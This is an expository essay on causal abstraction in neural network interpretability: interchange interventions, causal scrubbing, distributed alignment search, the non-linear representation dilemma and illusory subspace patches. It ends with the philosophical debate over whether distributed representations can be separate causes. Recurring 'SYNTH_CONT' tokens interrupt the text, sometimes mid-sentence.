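Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) on one run shows that the answer on that run didn't depend on which of the two values the hidden units had. An engineer who says that the network works by comparing its two pairs has to know that all such replacements turn out as the comparison predicts. A simpler causal model is a *causal abstraction* of a detailed one when it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed one. Here the detailed model is the small network, and the simpler one compares the items within each pair and then compares the results.

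### Run then map, or map then run

Written as a causal model, the procedure has the four inputs and three further variables:

- B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if x₃ = x₄, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

Two maps connect the network N to this algorithm A. The map τ turns a complete list of the network's values into values for the algorithm's variables, and ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm an *exact transformation* of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

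τ(Run(N after i)) = Run(A after ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Both must give the same values. The maps must also reach every state of the algorithm and every intervention on it that we want to consider. Finally, ω must respect inclusion, so that adding to an intervention on the network never removes anything from the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

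Suppose we give the network the input (1, 0, 0, 0) and write (0, 0) into h₁ and h₂. The output is 0, which τ translates as C = 1, meaning that the relations are alike. If we instead translate the patch first, ω turns it into "set B₁ to 1". B₂ is already 1, so C is again 1.

A *constructive abstraction* is an exact transformation in which each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of network variables. The groups don't overlap, and some network variables may belong to no group. In our case B₁ gets h₁ and h₂, B₂ gets h₃ and h₄, C gets the output, and the second hidden layer has no counterpart. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to build any such alignment. We drop the variables without a counterpart, merge each group into one variable, and then merge some of that variable's values. Only the last operation turns activation values into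 a coarse property, since it merges (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "different". They connect this operation with Yablo's demand that causes be proportional to their effects.

Because of this merging, writing (1, 0) and writing (0, 1) both count as setting B₁ to 0. The equation holds only if they have the same effect on the answer. So where abstraction holds, "set B₁ to 0" isn't ambiguous in the way "lower total cholesterol" was, at least for the effects the algorithm describes.

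The equation needn't hold for values that no input produces, such as (1, 1), and researchers usually leave the map undefined for them. We therefore can't tell from a successful abstraction whether the later layers respond to the units being unequal or to their sum being above zero, since only such values have one property without the other.

### All 256 swaps

Researchers usually test for abstraction with *interchange interventions*, a form of activation patching in which they take the new value from a donor run and make the matching swap in the algorithm. The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to choose a base run and a donor run. For each pair, we replace the base run's values of h₁ and h₂ with the donor's.

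| Change to (h₁, h₂) | Swaps | Does the exact value change? | Does "different" or "same" change? | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0, 0) | 64 | no | no | no |
| (1, 0) to (1, 0), or (0, 1) to (0, 1) | 32 | no | no | no |
| (1, 0) to (0, 1), or the reverse | 32 | yes | no | no |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) to (0, 0) | 64 | yes | yes | yes |
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 64 | yes | yes | yes |

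The coarse property changes in 128 swaps, and the answer changes in exactly those. The algorithm therefore predicts the answer correctly in all 256 cases. The share of correct predictions is called *interchange intervention accuracy*, and here it is 100%. It is also 100% for the 256 swaps of h₃ and h₄, and for the 4,096 ways of patching both pairs at once from two donors.

The 128 swaps that change the answer are not evidence for the coarse property over the exact value, because they change both. Another 96 swaps overwrite the two units with exact copies of their own values, so they could not have changed the answer. Only the remaining 32 swaps can separate the two explanations, because they change the exact value and keep the property. None of them changed the answer, though some should have if the answer depended on the exact value itself rather than only on the property.

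Swaps can also distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers. One rival algorithm copies the first item, x₁, into a variable and does all the comparing in one final step. It solves the task for every input. When the base input is (0, 0, 0, 0) and the donor input is (1, 1, 0, 0), however, its prediction about the swap is wrong. If h₁ and h₂ held the rival's copy of x₁, the swap would turn the first pair from (0, 0) into (1, 0), and the answer should change. The answer stays the same because the two units are at (0, 0) on both runs. The rival predicts correctly only when the base and the donor have the same x₂, which is 128 swaps out of 256, or chance level.

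### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and others introduced *causal scrubbing*, a method that relies entirely on swaps that should make no difference. An engineer begins with a hypothesis about which components matter for a behaviour and which variable of a simple algorithm each of them carries. As Geiger and colleagues describe the procedure, she then replaces the input to every connection in the network. For connections that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, she draws donors at random from all inputs. For the others, she draws at random only from inputs that give the algorithm's variable the same value as the base input does. The donors' own activations come from further donors chosen by the same rule, and so on back to the inputs. The hypothesis scores well if the network still performs its task.

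Suppose someone thinks that h₁ and h₂ in the small network matter only through whether h₁ is 1. In 160 swaps, the base and donor runs match on whether h₁ is 1. Scrubbing would show that this hypothesis is wrong, because 64 of those swaps change the answer, for example by replacing (0, 0) with (0, 1). The hypothesis that only "different" or "same" matters passes the test, because none of its 128 swaps changes the answer.

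The hypothesis that the exact value matters also passes. It allows only donors with the same exact value, and those 96 swaps change nothing. Scrubbing can therefore reject a hypothesis that leaves out something relevant, but not one that includes irrelevant detail. Geiger and colleagues point out that the method uses the algorithm only to choose donors and never intervenes on it. An engineer who wants to favour a coarse property over its realisers needs some swaps that change the property, to show that it matters, and others that change only the realiser, to show that the remaining detail doesn't.

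### Searching for the right directions

In a trained network, the variables an algorithm needs may not correspond to individual units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that answers "yes" only when both its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The output is the sum of the two units' values minus 1.8, and a positive output means "yes".

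The hidden units are at about (−0.34, 0.94) with input (0, 1) and about (0.60, 1.28) with input (1, 1). If the first unit carried the first input, patching its value from the second run into the first should change the answer to "yes". Instead the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "no". If we rotate both activations back by 20 degrees, replace the first run's first coordinate with the second run's, and rotate forward again, the first run's activation becomes (0.60, 1.28). The output is then 0.08, which means "yes". The network therefore contains the first input as a separate cause, along a direction tilted 20 degrees from the first unit's axis.

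The rotation is an example of a *translation*, a one-to-one redescription that loses no information. An algorithm is an *abstraction under translation* of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the translated network. For example, we can redescribe h₁ and h₂ by their sum and difference, then patch only the sum. If the base run has (1, 0) and the donor has (0, 0), the patched units are at (0.5, −0.5), which have the donor's sum and the base run's difference. All 256 of these swaps also agree with the algorithm, and patching only the difference never changes the answer.

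*Distributed alignment search* finds a suitable rotation automatically:

1. The engineer chooses a layer, and decides how many dimensions of the rotated layer to assign to each variable of the algorithm.
2. She rotates the activations of a base run and one or more donor runs, overwrites the assigned dimensions of the base run with the donors', rotates back and lets the later layers compute an output.
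3. She compares this output with what the algorithm gives after the matching swap, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch.

The search changes neither the network nor the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues applied the search to a three-layer network trained on the task of comparing two pairs. The network's accuracy was perfect, even on objects absent from its training data. They tried three algorithms that solve the task. One computes both relations, one computes only the first pair's relation before the final step, and one copies the first object. The accuracies below are for layers of 16 units, with 8 dimensions for the rotated search. "Groups of units" gives the best result of a brute-force search without rotation.

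| Algorithm | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | rotation | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Both relations | groups of units | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| First relation only | rotation | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First relation only | groups of units | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Copy of the first object | rotation | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Copy of the first object | groups of units | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

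Chance is 0.50. So in layer 1 the two relations are separate causes of the answer, along directions that no grouping of units comes close to matching. Geiger and colleagues report the best of three searches, measured on the same data they used to fit the rotation. In most settings the score was also slightly below perfect, from 0.88 to 0.99. These scores are averages, so they don't settle a causal claim about a single run.

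#### Has the network computed the property yet?

Patching can give a perfect score even where the network has not yet compared anything. In the small network, if we patch the *inputs* x₁ and x₂ together instead of the hidden layers, all 256 swaps agree with the algorithm. This happens because the pair of inputs determines whether they differ, and the later layers then make the comparison.

Geiger and colleagues check for this by searching for a further rotation inside the directions they have found, to see whether these split into representations of the individual objects. In the network that compares pairs they don't, and the best attempt to find the first object scored only 0.51. The team also took BERT, an early language model, and trained it further to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the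 same sentence with "car". In layer 9 they found a perfect match with an algorithm that registers whether one word entails the other and whether the sentence contains a negation. But here the supposed representation of entailment did split into representations of the two words, with an accuracy of 0.98.

The coarse property "the first word entails the second" predicted the effects of those swaps without error, even though the layer held two words and the model had not yet computed the relation between them. Claiming that a property is a cause *at a certain place* in a network therefore requires the check as well as the score.

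### A mapping for every algorithm

The definition of abstraction under translation doesn't require the translation to be a rotation. Any one-to-one redescription will do, however contorted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the notion trivial. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
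2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always give different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible output can result from some activation.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, *every* algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network under some translation, if we test it only with values from inputs or earlier swaps. Sutter and colleagues also show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for an untrained language model of the standard type, if we ignore rounding.

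A small circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows how a redescription can produce an algorithm that a system doesn't seem to follow. The circuit has the same four inputs as our network, and two inner variables. D₁ is 1 if the first pair is the same. D₂ is 1 if the two relations are alike, which the circuit works out from all four inputs in one step. The output C copies D₂, and D₁ has no effect on anything in the circuit. We can redescribe the circuit with two new variables. B₁ is D₁, and B₂ is 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal. Then B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair is the same, and C is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal. This is the algorithm that compares both pairs. But to set B₁ to 0 without disturbing B₂, we have to set D₁ to 0 and also make D₂ equal to 1 exactly when the second pair differs, and only the change to D₂ affects the output.

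The theorem doesn't apply to our thirteen-variable network because the network's first hidden layer loses information. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) produce the same activation there. The rival algorithm that copies x₁ requires different results when these two inputs serve as donors, but no mapping of that layer, however complicated, can get different results from identical activations. The claim about the network's algorithm is therefore testable because the only information the layer keeps about the first pair is how its two values are related. Large networks usually don't lose information in this way, since they keep much that they don't need for a given answer.

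#### What flexible mappings did in practice

Sutter and colleagues then searched for increasingly complex mappings. The simplest used the units as they are, the next used rotations, and the most complex used a *reversible network*, a neural network that can also run backwards. On the task of comparing pairs, rotations gave the familiar good results in early layers and poor ones in layer 3. With reversible networks, both relations seemed to be present in every layer. The most complex mapping still exceeded 80% in an untrained network with random weights.

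They also used indirect object identification, the task on which backup heads had been found in GPT-2 small. The algorithm registers the order of the two names and uses it to pick the recipient's name. The Pythia language models they tested had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task, but a mapping existed for all of them. For models with random weights, the match was perfect at every size. The 410-million-parameter model starts to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping achieved almost perfect accuracy at every stage before and after that.

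A model with random weights doesn't output the right names, so it can't be following the algorithm. A flexible mapping can still succeed by learning to turn each swapped state into an activation from which the model happens to output the right name, but then the mapping itself has solved the task.

The searches didn't always succeed. Copying the first object stayed near 50% even with the most complex mapping, although the theorem implies that a perfect mapping exists for it. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their reversible network. They stress that their proof shows only that a mapping exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work for new inputs.

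### Waking a dormant pathway

Patching can mislead even when the search is restricted to straight directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a subspace (one or more directions in a layer) can change the output as if it had changed a feature, when it has actually activated a "dormant parallel pathway".

A toy case with three hidden units illustrates this possibility. Let the input x be 0 or 1. Units p and r both copy x, and unit q is 0 for every input. The output is r + 2q, so p has no effect on it. On ordinary runs, the output equals x because of r alone.

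An engineer now patches the sum p + q from a donor run with x = 1 into a base run with x = 0, leaving the difference p − q unchanged. The sum rises from 0 to 1, so p and q both become 0.5, and the output is 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, as if x were 1. The patch also works in reverse, so the engineer might conclude that the network stores x in p + q and computes the output from it. But the sum correlates with x only because of p, which has no influence on the output, and the patch changes the output only through q, which never varies on unpatched runs. Neither p nor q contributed to the output on those runs.

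She can find the mistake by patching p and q completely from the donor. They become 1 and 0, and the output stays at 0. Replacing both units has no effect, even though a direction within them seemed to carry the feature. In the network that compares pairs, by contrast, patching the sum of h₁ and h₂ gives the same answers as patching both units completely.

Makelov and colleagues conclude only that it takes additional evidence to show that a model uses a patched subspace, not that patching subspaces is useless. Wu and others published a reply in 2024, which Sutter and colleagues count among the counterarguments to critiques of this kind. It is also easy to be too suspicious of patching. Changing h₁ from 1 to 0 in our network changes the sum of h₁ and h₂, which later layers use, and also their difference, which they don't use. As in the toy case, the patched direction mixes a part that has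 influence with a part that has none. But the effect of h₁ is not an illusion, since the part with influence also varies on ordinary runs and affects the answer there. Patching p + q is misleading because q is active only when someone patches it.

### Which mappings to allow

If some restriction on mappings is necessary, the question is which one, and whether there is a reason for it beyond avoiding the theorem.

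#### Linear mappings

Most interpretability researchers allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. One reason for this restriction is that a layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can extract a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. In the Pythia experiments, the restriction also helped distinguish the fully trained model from earlier versions, because linear mappings approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained one.

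Allowing only linear maps may exclude real causes, however. Róbert Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that a vector's direction stored the symbol and its size stored the symbol's position, so no rotation separates the positions. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Both statements can be true, because a concept can be present in a layer without being a cause of the output.

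Linearity doesn't guarantee a meaningful result either. When Geiger and colleagues applied their search to untrained networks, accuracy was at chance for small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A large enough set of random directions will include some that do what the algorithm requires.

#### New inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that abstraction under translation is enough to implement an algorithm. They also see a benefit in the triviality theorem, because its proof shows how to control a network in terms of the algorithm's concepts. They think the intuition that some networks don't *really* follow a given algorithm comes from our interest in what a system will do in cases we have not observed. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing relations, she should also be able to solve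 it with arrows pointing up and down, as long as she can tell them apart. A contorted mapping that fits the original shapes gives no reason to expect a network to generalize in this way.

Jing Huang and others provided some evidence for the connection in 2025. They used only linear mappings and found that locating an algorithm's variables in a language model helps predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two numbers might be given prices in Turkish lira instead. According to Geiger and colleagues, the models in that work tended to answer correctly roughly when they had matched the new input to an existing procedure.

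But new inputs are a demanding test only if they differ in kind from the old ones. Sutter and colleagues measured all their accuracies on held-out examples, and the untrained Pythia models still scored 100%. So a mapping that itself performs the computation attributed to the model can generalise to new sentences of the same kind.

#### Simplicity

We usually look for short algorithms, and Geiger and colleagues suggest that this is no coincidence, since learning systems also seem to find compact solutions. But a short algorithm doesn't make an explanation simple if the mapping is long, so a fair measure of simplicity has to count both. The mapping for B₁ in the small network just adds two numbers and checks whether the sum is above zero, while the mapping in the untrained Pythia models is an eight-layer neural network.

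The training experiments give some support to such a measure. During the 410-million-parameter model's training, simpler and simpler mappings became sufficient. Mappings of one or two layers failed at first but eventually became perfect. The complexity of the simplest successful mapping therefore tracked something the model had learned. But nobody has a principled way to decide when a mapping is too complex. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the *non-linear representation dilemma* and compare it with an earlier debate over *probes*, small models trained to read a concept out of a network's activations. That debate produced several proposals for weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but no agreement.

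An engineer doesn't need a fixed threshold if she runs the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the score is just as high there, it is due to the mapping. If it is much lower, the mapping found something that training put into the network.

Even with good restrictions, more than one algorithm may pass the test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Sutter et al., 2025) shows that many algorithms can be aligned with the same network. This is sometimes harmless. For example, the algorithm that computes only the first relation before its final step fits our network as well as the one that computes both, because it is the same account with a detail left out.

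### A cause, or an accurate description?

Geiger and colleagues' papers suggest two interpretations of what it means for a coarse property to pass every test. In *Causal Abstraction*, they say that an exact transformation captures the idea of two models being consistent descriptions of the same causal situation, which suggests that there is one set of causes, described in two ways. In the paper on computational explanation, they adopt Woodward's approach to explanation, which suggests that B₁, or whether the first pair is the same or different, is itself a cause.

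On the descriptive reading, abstraction neither strengthens nor weakens the exclusion argument. Kim could accept all 256 swap results. He would say that the values of h₁ and h₂ produced the output each time, and that the algorithm reliably summarises what they do. His opponent could reply that if there is only one causal situation, there is no second cause for the activation values to exclude.

On the difference-making reading, the exclusion principle is false. The values (1, 0) were sufficient for the answer, but the difference they realised was also a cause of it. The 32 swaps that changed only the exact value are the important evidence on this reading, because they show that the answer varies with the property and not with the exact values that realise it.

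The circuit with the idle variable D₁ shows a drawback of this reading. The circuit's answer doesn't depend on D₁ when we describe it in terms of D₁ and D₂, but it does depend on B₁ when we describe it in terms of B₁ and B₂, although B₁ and D₁ always have the same value. The descriptions conflict because they hold different variables fixed. Changing D₁ while holding D₂ fixed leaves the answer unchanged, but changing D₁ while holding B₂ fixed also changes D₂, and therefore the answer. Both descriptions are complete and correct. If appearing as a cause in an accurate model were enough to be a cause, the first pair's relation would be a cause in a circuit where nothing reads it. By the triviality theorem, the variables of every algorithm that fits a large network's behaviour would also be causes.

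The restrictions on mappings solve this problem only if they track something about causes. Whether D₁ affects the answer shouldn't depend on what we want to predict, even though predicting behaviour on new inputs is a good reason to prefer one explanation to another. A better criterion is what later components read. In the circuit, the output reads only D₂, so a change to D₁ alone can't reach it. In our network, the second hidden layer reads the sum of h₁ and h₂, which on ordinary runs is above zero exactly when the pair differs. The coarse property therefore passes without an inventive mapping, while p + q in the toy case fails because the output reads q and not p. The criterion is harder to apply in a large language model, where later layers may read many directions, most of them irrelevant to any one answer.

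On the descriptive reading, abstraction shows only that a description is accurate. An engineer who takes this view of the algorithm has to take it of the activation values too. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that exact transformations can be chained, so if the algorithm is an abstraction of the network and the network is an abstraction of the chip, then the algorithm is an abstraction of the chip. The activation values are then one more level of abstraction above the chip, and they have no more advantage here than they had in the exclusion argument.

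## Can one representation be a separate cause when many share the same units?

In the small network, each pair has its own two units in the first hidden layer, so an engineer can change what the network represents about one pair without affecting the other. In trained networks, a single unit often carries several features, and overwriting it disturbs them all. This makes it less clear how one feature could cause an output while another, carried by the same units, plays no part. Philosophers took up this problem around 1990, when it seemed to cast doubt on whether beliefs exist.

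### One belief rather than another

Alice goes to her office. She wants to send email and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would have been enough to take her there. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, point out that we still assume there is a fact about which desire moved her. Perhaps she went only to see her assistant, and her wish to send email played no part that day.

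We make the same assumption about beliefs. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the train, his belief about the hotel, or both. Common sense assumes that one of these three is what happened.

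Ramsey and colleagues call the assumption behind such cases *propositional modularity*. It combines three claims about beliefs and desires:

- They are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one and keep the rest. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.
- They have meanings.
- They help to cause other beliefs and desires, and eventually behaviour.

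Many older models of memory fit these claims. In a semantic network like those Collins and Quillian described in 1972, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node without changing the others and check which nodes a search activated.

### Sixteen propositions in four hidden units

Ramsey and colleagues built a neural network to show how differently memory could work. Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight input units encode an animal and the other eight encode an attribute. The training set contained ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". Training adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true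 and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither proposition was in the training set.

They then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would be one new node. But the two networks' weights differed in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the new proposition.

The argument from these networks runs as follows:

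1. Common sense is committed to propositional modularity, so there is generally a fact about whether a particular belief helped to cause a particular inference or action.
2. In networks like A, each weight and hidden unit helps to store many propositions, and many weights and units take part in every judgement.
3. So no distinct part or state of the network represents one particular proposition, and it makes no sense to ask whether that representation helped to cause a judgement.
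4. Therefore, if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs of the kind that common sense describes.

Ramsey and colleagues defend only this conditional conclusion, and don't claim that human memory works this way. They also restrict it to networks offered as models of cognition itself. The argument doesn't apply to a network that only shows how the brain carries out a more conventional process, with a separate symbol for each belief.

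They add that indefinitely many networks could store "Dogs have fur" and have nothing in common that a description of their weights would reveal. This is multiple realisation again, now across networks, and it doesn't by itself prevent the belief from being a cause, just as it didn't prevent the inequality of h₁ and h₂ from being one. The harder problem arises within a single network, where the realisers of different beliefs overlap.

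### Stored beliefs and active states

Each proposition produces its own pattern of activation in the hidden layer, so these patterns are candidates for the discrete states that Ramsey and colleagues say are missing. The belief that dogs have fur, for example, would be the pattern that "Dogs have fur" produces. Ramsey and colleagues reject this proposal because beliefs last longer than the patterns do. A person may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it until today, whereas an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the relevant input.

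Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested identifying the belief with a lasting *disposition* to produce the pattern, much as a dry sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water. Ramsey and colleagues accept that the disposition lasts, but deny that it is discrete. In Network A, the same weights underlie the dispositions to respond to different propositions, so they see no way to say that one disposition helped produce a judgement and another didn't.

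An engineer with a network model of Clouseau would therefore have to distinguish two questions. One is whether the information about the hotel stored in the weights contributed to the run on which the model concluded that the butler was lying. The other is whether a feature for "the hotel is closed", already active on that run, affected the later layers.

### Clark's test and Stich's answer

Andy Clark argued in *Beyond Eliminativism* that the networks don't threaten beliefs. He said that a good higher-level description can group together mechanisms that differ physically, and that talk of beliefs may do this even if it doesn't pick out discrete processing states. He and Stich debated this in a pair of papers, *Radical Ascent* (1991).

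According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark agrees that particular beliefs must be able to cause particular actions, but thinks that counterfactuals can tell us which ones do. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She wouldn't have dialled if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would have dialled even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. So the belief about the crash was a cause and the belief about cats wasn't, wherever in her brain they are stored.

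Stich replies with the example of Clouseau. Suppose that only the belief about the train led Clouseau to his conclusion, but that without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test then wrongly implies that the belief about the train wasn't a cause. Stich calls this overdetermination, but if the belief about the hotel played no part in Clouseau's reasoning, it is a case of preemption, as when Suzy throws her rock and Billy would have thrown his if she hadn't.

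The remedy is again to hold the backup fixed. If Clouseau loses his belief about the train while his belief about the hotel stays idle, he doesn't conclude that the butler is lying. But doing this in a network requires changing one representation while holding another fixed, and Ramsey and colleagues deny that networks like A allow this. Even Clark's simpler test requires removing a single proposition, and an engineer who retrains Network A without "Cats have fur" can't assume she has removed only that, because retraining may change weights throughout the network. Counterfactuals don't let us avoid the question of whether representations are separate, because we have to know what removing a belief would involve.

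Stich had meanwhile come to doubt the last step of the original argument. A theory can be badly wrong about things that exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets, or it can describe something that doesn't exist, such as phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues had expected that if their networks were right, beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston. A year later, Stich thought that there is often no fact about which kind of mistake a theory has made. That weakens the case against the existence of beliefs, but it leaves open whether one belief can have a causal effect while another has none.

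### Must a distinct cause have a distinct place?

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) grants that common sense treats beliefs as internal causes, and even that it is committed to something like propositional modularity. She objects to inferring from shared weights that there are no separate causes. That inference assumes that a representation can cause something only if it is a discrete part of the network, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for that assumption.

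Egan compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as a distinct cause of the disease, although the chemical structure that realises it may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could have a distinct role in psychology even if what realises it looks arbitrary in a description of the network.

Egan calls her account of common sense *minimalism*. On this account, people take beliefs to be internal causes but have no shared view about how they are realised. By the age of six or seven, children can explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, and Egan finds no evidence that they think each belief needs its own structure in the brain. Common sense could still turn out to be false. If Martian scientists moved most people's bodies by remote control, those people's own beliefs wouldn't cause their behaviour. But discovering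 that memories share connections wouldn't show that beliefs don't cause behaviour.

Egan's objection shows that the argument needs another premise, but not that any proposition stored in Network A actually has a causal role of its own. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) tried to show that a stored representation can have such a role. They offered a network as a counterexample to the idea that representations stored in the same units and connections must all be active together. A critic can reply that no feature of their model is both truly distributed and causally discrete.

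Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, rejects a sharp choice between the two. A belief explains an action only against a background of other beliefs, desires and skills, so common sense requires only that beliefs be moderately discrete. Corbi thinks networks can meet this weaker requirement because some stored representations can be more operative than others on a given occasion. But we need a test for which representations are more operative, and a case with two units can provide one.

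### Two features in two units

Suppose that the units u₁ and u₂ carry two features on the run where a model of Clouseau reaches its conclusion. The *train feature*, which registers that the train is out of service, lies along the direction (1, 1). The *hotel feature*, which registers that the hotel is closed, lies along (1, −1). Each has a strength of 1, so the activation is

(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0)

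Adding several features in the same units is called *superposition*, although many engineers use the word only for layers with more features than units. The units in this example can take negative values, unlike those in the small network. If the two units' values are u₁ and u₂, the strength of the train feature is (u₁ + u₂)/2 and the strength of the hotel feature is (u₁ − u₂)/2.

Two later units read this activation. The *sum unit* computes u₁ + u₂, and the *difference unit* computes u₁ − u₂.

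| Intervention | Activation | Train feature | Hotel feature | Sum unit | Difference unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Zero u₁ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero u₂ | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove the direction (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove the direction (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Removing one direction at a time separates the two features, but ablating single units doesn't. Zeroing u₁ removes both features, and zeroing u₂ changes nothing because the features cancel there, so it is already 0. Removing the train feature's direction lowers the sum unit from 2 to 0, while removing the hotel feature's direction leaves it at 2. So the train feature was a cause of the sum unit's value, and the hotel feature, though present at full strength, was not. The hotel feature did affect the difference unit, which depends on it alone.

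An engineer who only tried to read the features from the activation would find both but couldn't tell which one the sum unit used. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this kind of evidence to the ripples made by throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information.

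The example shows that discrete causal roles don't require discrete units. It also makes Clark's test possible, because the engineer can remove the train feature without changing the hotel feature. If a later backup unit would then respond to the hotel feature, she can freeze that unit at its original value, as she froze R in the earlier circuit.

### Two memories in the same weights

The same thing can happen with stored information, which Ramsey and colleagues mainly had in mind. Suppose an output unit with two weights must output 1 for both a question about the train, with input (1, 1), and a question about the hotel, with input (1, −1). Weights of (0.5, 0.5) would store only the answer about the train, and weights of (0.5, −0.5) only the answer about the hotel. Their sum, (1, 0), stores both.

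When the input is (1, 1), the stored answer about the train contributes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to the output, and the stored answer about the hotel contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. So the memory of the hotel doesn't affect the output on that run, although each memory has a share in both weights. The engineer can also delete the hotel memory by subtracting (0.5, −0.5) from the weights. The unit still outputs 1 for the question about the train, but now outputs 0 for the question about the hotel. This corresponds to Henry forgetting only where the keys are.

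The two memories stay separate because their inputs are perpendicular, meaning that multiplying (1, 1) and (1, −1) number by number and adding the results gives 0. But the inputs to Network A overlap heavily. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each switch on eight of the 16 input units, six of them shared. The four hidden units also allow at most four independent directions, so the 16 propositions can't each have their own.

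Ramsey and colleagues may therefore be right about Network A. But sharing units and weights isn't enough to prevent its propositions from having separate causal roles, because the two memories in the example also share both weights and still have separate roles.

Rotating the axes would give each of these memories its own coordinate, so a critic could rightly say that they aren't really distributed. This supports the same conclusion, that information can be spread across every unit and weight an engineer can point to and still function discretely.

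### Are the parts of a sum really there?

The belief that John loves Mary involves John, Mary and the relation between them, and it differs from the belief that Mary loves John. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks can't explain thoughts like these unless they implement a system of symbols. As Corbi explains, they require a complex representation to have *constituents*, parts with their own contents that give the whole its content. A modeller can label some units "John", but they held that the label has no effect on the processing.

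In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky introduced the *tensor product representation*, a method for representing structure without separate symbols. It assigns a vector to each *filler*, such as John or Mary, and to each *role*, such as lover or loved. To put John in the role of lover, we multiply each number in John's vector by each number in the role's vector. We do the same for the other roles and add the results to represent the whole structure.

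Let John be (1, 1), Mary (1, −1), lover (1, 1) and loved (1, −1). Four units then represent the two thoughts as follows:

- "John loves Mary" is (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, −1, −1, 1) = (2, 0, 0, 2).
- "Mary loves John" is (1, 1, −1, −1) + (1, −1, 1, −1) = (2, 0, 0, −2).

No unit stands for John, and the two middle units are at 0 for both thoughts. But a later unit that adds all four values gets 4 when John is the lover and 0 when Mary is.

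Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) rejected this solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. They held that the constituents of a symbolic representation are causes, and that Smolensky's vectors have no such constituents. A reader or a machine can respond to the word "John" in the written sentence "John loves Mary", but the vector (2, 0, 0, 2) contains only four numbers. Fodor (1997) continued the dispute in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* when Smolensky claimed to have solved the problem in principle with vectors that encode the tree structures of symbolic representations.

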